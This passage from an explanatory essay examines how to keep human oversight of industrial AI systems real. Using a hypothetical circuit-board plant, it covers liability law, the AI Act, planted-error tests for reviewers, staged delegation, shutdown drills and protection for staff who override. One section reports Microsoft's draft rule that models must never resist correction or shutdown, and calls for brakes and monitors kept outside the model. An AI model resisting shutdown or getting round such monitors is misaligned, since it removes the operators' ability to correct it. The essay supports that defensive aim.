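The EU's new Product Liability Directive will let people claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving that the maker was careless. It covers injury, but not damage to property used only for business. If the circuit-board plant loses a day's production because of a bad schedule, its contract with the vendor will probably determine who pays. The Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

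In *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?*, Kuntz (2026) argues that the business using an agent is responsible for it, and that each agent needs a named owner. Kuntz works for a company that sells industrial agents, which benefits if responsibility falls on its customers. A named owner is useful if she can change what the agent may do or take it out of service. Otherwise, she takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

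### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people usually can't do the oversight these policies expect. Worse, he argued, the policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the people who chose it to the staff who use it. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* applies his criticism to the AI Act.

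The evidence on reviewers supports much of this, since many miss a machine's mistakes or reject its good advice. But the AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks and meet standards for data quality, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight under Article 14 is aimed especially at the risks that remain. People can also be useful when they have information that the system lacks, as the car-parts merchants did about new products. Removing the right to override would lose that information and leave a worker with nobody to appeal to.

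Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could proceed. Private factories have no such public review, but a German works council can do something similar by demanding evidence before it agrees to a system. This answers Green's objection better than Article 14 does, because an employer could comply with Article 14 by assigning a trained overseer without ever finding out whether she catches errors.

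### Which rules protect real authority?

The strongest protections limit a machine physically or let people stop a system before it starts. The robot technician's switch works even if her manager disagrees, and a works council can delay a monitoring system until the employer offers acceptable terms. The GDPR can also protect real authority, since courts have rejected symbolic review, but usually only after someone has been harmed and complained. Article 14 of the AI Act will mainly secure formal authority and the tools to use it. The overseer's real authority will depend largely on her workload and on how her employer treats her when she says no.

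Few of these rules cover strategic decisions. If an AI system recommends that the company close its circuit-board business and build batteries, neither the AI Act's high-risk rules nor the GDPR requires a person to review the decision. Company law in places such as Germany and Delaware does require directors to be human and to inform themselves before they decide. But courts rarely question a business decision that directors made in good faith and with reasonable information, so a board could follow the system's advice every time and still comply.

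Germany comes closest to an outside check on strategy. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in the country, workers' representatives usually hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and oversees their plans. These representatives can ask where a proposal came from and why the managers rejected the alternatives. But the shareholders can choose the chair, who has the deciding vote if the board ties twice.

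## Which arrangements keep a human final say real?

A company can meet every legal duty on human oversight and still employ a reviewer whose reviews have no effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". Companies can do a lot to avoid it before any law requires them to, but the evidence on what works is uneven. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI is either theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks. Some of the most useful evidence therefore comes from airports, cockpits and nuclear power stations.

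According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on how detectable the AI's errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether her interventions work. Asking her to approve everything does not improve any of these.

### Sorting decisions instead of approving them all

Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes a manufacturer whose AI system works overnight and leaves a long queue of recommendations, none of which takes effect until somebody approves it. The manufacturer can claim that people are in control, but it has mostly created a bottleneck. The article suggests sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. The hypothetical circuit-board plant could do it like this:

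| Decision | What a mistake could cost | Can the plant undo it? | Can software check it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two orders on one line | Minutes | Until the line starts | Yes | The system |
| Moving an order to a later day | A customer | Until the original slot has passed | Only against the contract | The planner |
| Changing the soldering temperature | A batch of boards | No | Partly, on a test board | An engineer at first, then the system within her limits |
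| Closing a line | Years of business | Slowly | No | The directors |

The same action can belong in different rows at different times. Stopping a machine is harmless during a planned changeover but may ruin a batch an hour later, so the rules must account for what the plant is making. Most of the effort goes into writing these rules and keeping them up to date.

Choosing the right cases for human review can save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

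The system won't flag a case where it is confidently wrong. The plant can reduce this problem by using plain facts to choose which cases to check, such as the customer and the number of days an order has moved, and by checking a random sample of the rest. This works less well for agents that take many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and that testing its behaviour thoroughly is too expensive for most companies.

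### Delegating in stages, with an expiry date

For each type of decision, the system starts by recommending, later acts unless somebody objects, and finally acts and reports. ENEOS moved its valve controller through similar stages. In Supply Chain Connect's *Should We Give AI Agency?*, the head of an industrial AI company compares these stages to an apprentice becoming a journeyman and then a master. The comparison is a little misleading, because a good apprentice usually learns to be careful in general, while software that does one task well may do the next one badly. Manufacturing Today therefore recommends widening the system's authority separately for each type of decision.

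A company should write down in advance what evidence it needs for each move. If a system makes n decisions without a serious failure, the true failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one schedule change in 10,000 leads to a disaster, the plant needs about 30,000 changes without one, which takes 75 days at 400 changes a day. A ten-day trial would show only that the rate is probably below one in 1,333. Even 75 days without a disaster in spring would be weak evidence of how the system will perform during the Christmas rush.

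The company also needs written conditions for moving the system back to recommending, such as a new supplier, a new version of the software or an error rate above 2%. The move should be automatic, because a manager under pressure to deliver will find reasons to wait. But if a software update sends every type of decision back to the planner on the same morning, she is again approving 400 orders in twenty minutes. A simpler scheduling program that takes over the routine orders would be a better fallback.

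An expiry date on each delegation covers slower changes that never trigger a written condition. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) compares AI agents to bank staff, whose signing powers are listed in an audited register, and observes that most companies have no such register for AI. Each entry could name the type of decision, its limits, the person responsible and the date the delegation ends unless the company renews it. Every year, the directors would then see everything the company had delegated to AI, including the ten small extensions that never reached them separately.

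No company seems to have published results from delegations that expire in this way. The nearest precedent is discouraging. From 1976, many American states set dates on which regulatory agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Several states later dropped the practice, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Managers could also start signing renewals without thinking, so the company should require fresh evidence for each one, such as the latest error rate.

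### Planting errors and testing overrides

A company can't learn how good its reviewers are by asking them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Airports have a better method, in which X-ray machines add pictures of guns and bombs to images of real bags, then tell the security officer whether she spotted them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

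Planted errors may also help reviewers catch real ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a problem for anyone reviewing a machine that seldom makes mistakes. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a T or an O that rarely appeared. When the researchers added screens that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found 75.6% of the other targets instead of 68.0%, without raising more false alarms. But in a related experiment, students got no better at finding a type of target that the researchers never planted.

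A factory that plants only wrong delivery dates may therefore get reviewers who are good mainly at spotting that kind of error. Planted errors also have to look real. The airport's officers judged that 34% of the planted images had visible flaws or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun where no terrorist would hide it. A reviewer who learns to recognise the fakes will have a measured catch rate that is higher than their true one.

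Planted errors mostly measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. To test whether her vetoes help, the company can let the machine's proposal go ahead in a random share of the cases she wanted to stop and compare the results with those where her veto stood, as Zalando did with its managers' discounts. It should leave out cases that could injure someone or lead to a worker losing her job.

Randomising can also show who is really deciding. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions that randomly varies which of several plausible scores staff see. If their decisions follow whichever score appears, the algorithm has much of the real authority. The plant could similarly choose at random between two equally good versions of its scheduler and check whether the planner's final schedule depends on which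 one she got.

These experiments are harder to run in a factory than in a shop. If the planner's veto puts the hospital's order back on Tuesday, some other order has to move, so the "machine" and "human" cases affect each other. Comparing whole days or separate lines avoids most of this but gives fewer comparisons. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several such designs, including some that randomise groups of people. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes the risk that people may also behave differently because of the experiment. A planner who knows that some of her vetoes won't count may put less thought into all of them.

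### Practising without the machine

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long worried that operators will forget their skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Operators at American nuclear plants have to pass a practical test every year, usually in a simulator that copies their own control room, and a written exam at least every two years.

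A factory can use both methods. At the circuit-board plant, the planner could schedule one of the eight lines by hand every Friday, before she sees the system's version. If her schedule produces 5% less than the system's would have, the plant loses 5% on one line in eight, one day in five, or about 0.13% of its output. She could also regularly compare her judgement with the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this kind of scheduled practice for people who review software, along with regular tests of how many planted faults they catch unaided.

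Working on ordinary days won't prepare an operator for the day when the scheduler fails and three lines are down. Airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to diagnose a failed instrument, so simulator sessions should concentrate on confusing and unfamiliar situations. The plant could run these sessions on its digital twin. ENEOS could also train operators in the simulator where its software was trained.

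For some work, practising doing it by hand is pointless because nobody could take over. An engineer can't run 980,000 circuit simulations by hand, so she would do better to practise finding faults in the results and to keep an older program that can do the job without the agent.

### Setting objectives and asking for rival options

In design and strategy, the most important human decision often comes before the machine's recommendation. Automation World's *Industrial AI's Next Challenge Is Deciding Who Makes The Decision?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that predicts that a critical machine will fail. Maintenance wants to shut the machine down, production has orders to fill, spare parts are three days away, and finance wants the cheapest option. An AI agent can weigh these aims only if somebody has already decided how much each one counts.

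Managers can write the weights down, for instance that a day's delay to a hospital order counts as much as four lost hours on a line. They can test the system on last year's hardest cases and change the weights where the answers look wrong. This forces departments to argue about priorities they used to settle case by case. The list of weights will never be complete, but managers can add to it when someone rightly overrides the system.

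For a large design or strategic decision, the company should also get options from someone who hasn't seen the machine's list. In the earlier example of twelve plausible strategies, three chosen at random included the directors' favourite a quarter of the time. Adding an independent second list of three would raise that chance to about 44%, but a second list that repeated the first would add nothing.

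Some experimental evidence supports organised disagreement. In 1986 the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups analyse a business case. Groups that had to debate two opposing plans, or appoint a critic, made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions, which may be why companies often prefer consensus.

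Another AI model can produce rival options much more cheaply than a team of people, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. A 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The company could give the second model different data, or ask people to draft at least one option before they see any of the models' options.

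### Keeping a brake that works

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that under the code a model must never resist correction or shutdown. It must also count any breach of conduct as a failure, which would remove the excuse that it was only trying to finish the task. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027. The code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and training may not fully achieve that.

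A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for controls that don't depend on the model's good behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that he wants an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and the limits on what it can reach and do to sit outside the model. He also wants no model to check its own work or to be the only one a company relies on for an important outcome. Nadella's argument that customers remain responsible whatever a supplier assures them suits Microsoft, which sells AI. His advice on controls is still good engineering, because a safeguard shouldn't rely on the system it guards, which is why an interlock has its own sensor.

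A shutdown procedure that nobody has tested may not work. The circuit-board plant could test its own four times a year by stopping the scheduler without warning, letting the ovens empty, returning to the last complete plan and timing the whole process. If each drill stops production for half an hour and the plant runs for 4,000 hours a year, it loses 0.05% of its output.

The drill should include the time it takes people to notice a problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes measures of oversight for AI developers, divides the delay into the time until a monitor raises a flag, the time until a person reviews it and the time until the problem is fixed. If these take five minutes, three hours and ten minutes, having someone answer the flags at night will help far more than a faster off switch.

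Even an excellent brake is meant for sudden failures. If a system slowly makes the boards harder to repair, there is never an obvious moment to use the brake, so the company also needs its expiry dates and rival options.

### Protecting people who say no

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding an AI should not hurt an employee's career, even where the company measures staff by how much work they get through. This makes sense because good decisions to override can look bad on an employee's record. If a good order gains 10 and a bad one loses 40, a planner should stop any order that she thinks has more than a 20% chance of being bad. Suppose she stops ten orders with a 30% chance each. On average, seven of these vetoes will be mistakes that forgo gains of 70, and three will be right and avoid losses of 120. The plant is 50 better off, but a manager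 who looks at her record will see that she was wrong 70% of the time.

When a reviewer vetoes an order from the scheduling system, the plant can charge the resulting idle hours to the system's budget instead of to her. It can limit discipline to cases where she was dishonest or ignored information she had. It can also ask her for a short reason when she approves a doubtful order, as well as when she rejects one, so that approving is not always less work.

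Easy ways to raise a concern also help. At Toyota's factories, an assembly worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line normally keeps moving to a fixed point and stops only if they can't solve the problem by then, so pulling the cord doesn't take much courage.

Some overrides make things worse, however, and protecting the person who makes them could encourage more. An early version of Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which put more people in jail. Human discretion can also add bias and inconsistency. The company should therefore protect the person without promising that she will keep every power to override. If a year of randomised tests shows that her vetoes of routine orders lose money, the company can stop sending her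 those orders without treating her as a failure.

### How would the planner's day change?

The planner used to have 400 orders and twenty minutes. Under the new rules, the system sends its schedule the morning before, which means working with slightly older stock figures, and only 28 orders a day wait for her. With about seven hours of working time, her day might look like this:

| Task | Orders a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
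|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing orders that the rules send her | 28 | 10 | 280 |
| Reviewing planted errors in the same queue | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Checking a random sample of the other orders | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Scheduling one line by hand, averaged over the week | – | – | 25 |
| **Total** | | | **375** |

That leaves 45 minutes for phone calls, including one to the hospital.

Suppose four of the 400 orders are bad, and the rules send her three of them along with 25 good ones. If she catches 70% of the bad orders she sees and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones, she prevents a loss of 84 a day and gives up 12.5 in gains. Her review is then worth about 71 a day, before subtracting her pay. When she rushed through all 400, her review cost the plant about 160 a day. The rules don't have to be very good for her review to break even. They need to send her about 12% of the bad orders, while 28 orders chosen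 at random would include 7% of them on average.

Two planted errors a day make 20 in two weeks, which is enough to notice if her catch rate has fallen from 70% to 20%. Measuring the rate precisely takes longer, and even after ten weeks and 100 planted errors, a measured rate of 70% could mean a true rate from about 60% to 78%. If she misses a planted error, the software has to restore the correct order before the line starts.

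She checks the sample of five to see whether the automatic orders have become much worse. If 5% of them were bad, one would turn up in her sample every four days on average. The sample is much too small to catch the one bad order a day that the rules miss.

The plant could test her vetoes by overriding one in five of them and letting the machine's proposal stand. She vetoes about three proposals a day, so the plant would have nearly 150 test cases after a year. The experiment would cost about 14 a day.

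### Which arrangements would survive competition?

Sorting decisions saves money, so companies will do it without a rule, although they may put too many in the automatic group. They will probably keep developing rival options too, because a second team costs little compared with a battery factory that turns out to be a mistake. Delegating in stages is in a company's interest while a system is new, but a company in a hurry will drop the later parts, such as waiting 75 days for evidence or letting a successful delegation expire.

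Practice and stop drills would reduce the circuit-board plant's annual output by nearly 0.2%. If its profit is 3% of sales, that could be as much as 6% of the profit. The benefit comes only in a rare emergency, and part of it goes to other companies, which can hire planners who have kept their skills. A common rule is therefore justified, at least for plants whose failures can hurt outsiders. Airlines accept the cost of simulators partly because their competitors have to pay it too.

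Planted errors cost little enough for a careful company to adopt alone, but it has little reason to publish a poor catch rate. A regulator can require the test and set a minimum catch rate, as happens at airports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes something similar for AI developers, who would report what share of planted flaws gets past both their automatic monitors and their staff. A rule for factories would need realistic errors for very different processes. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that regulators will choose between simple checklists and real tests of whether oversight works, and the tests need expertise that many small manufacturers don't have. An industry body could develop shared sets of errors for common tasks, but it would have to change them often enough that reviewers didn't learn them.

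A company has its own good reasons to want a way to stop the software it runs. But it can't inspect how a supplier trained the model, and a small manufacturer has little power to demand changes, so rules requiring models to accept shutdown have to apply to the suppliers.

A company can easily promise to protect staff who use a veto, but it will be tempted to break that promise when a veto needlessly stops eight production lines. The planner has to believe the promise before she risks a veto, and a union agreement or a law makes it more credible than a company handbook does. EU law already protects people who oversee the software on digital work platforms in this way, and lawmakers could extend that protection to factories with little burden on companies that want honest reviews.
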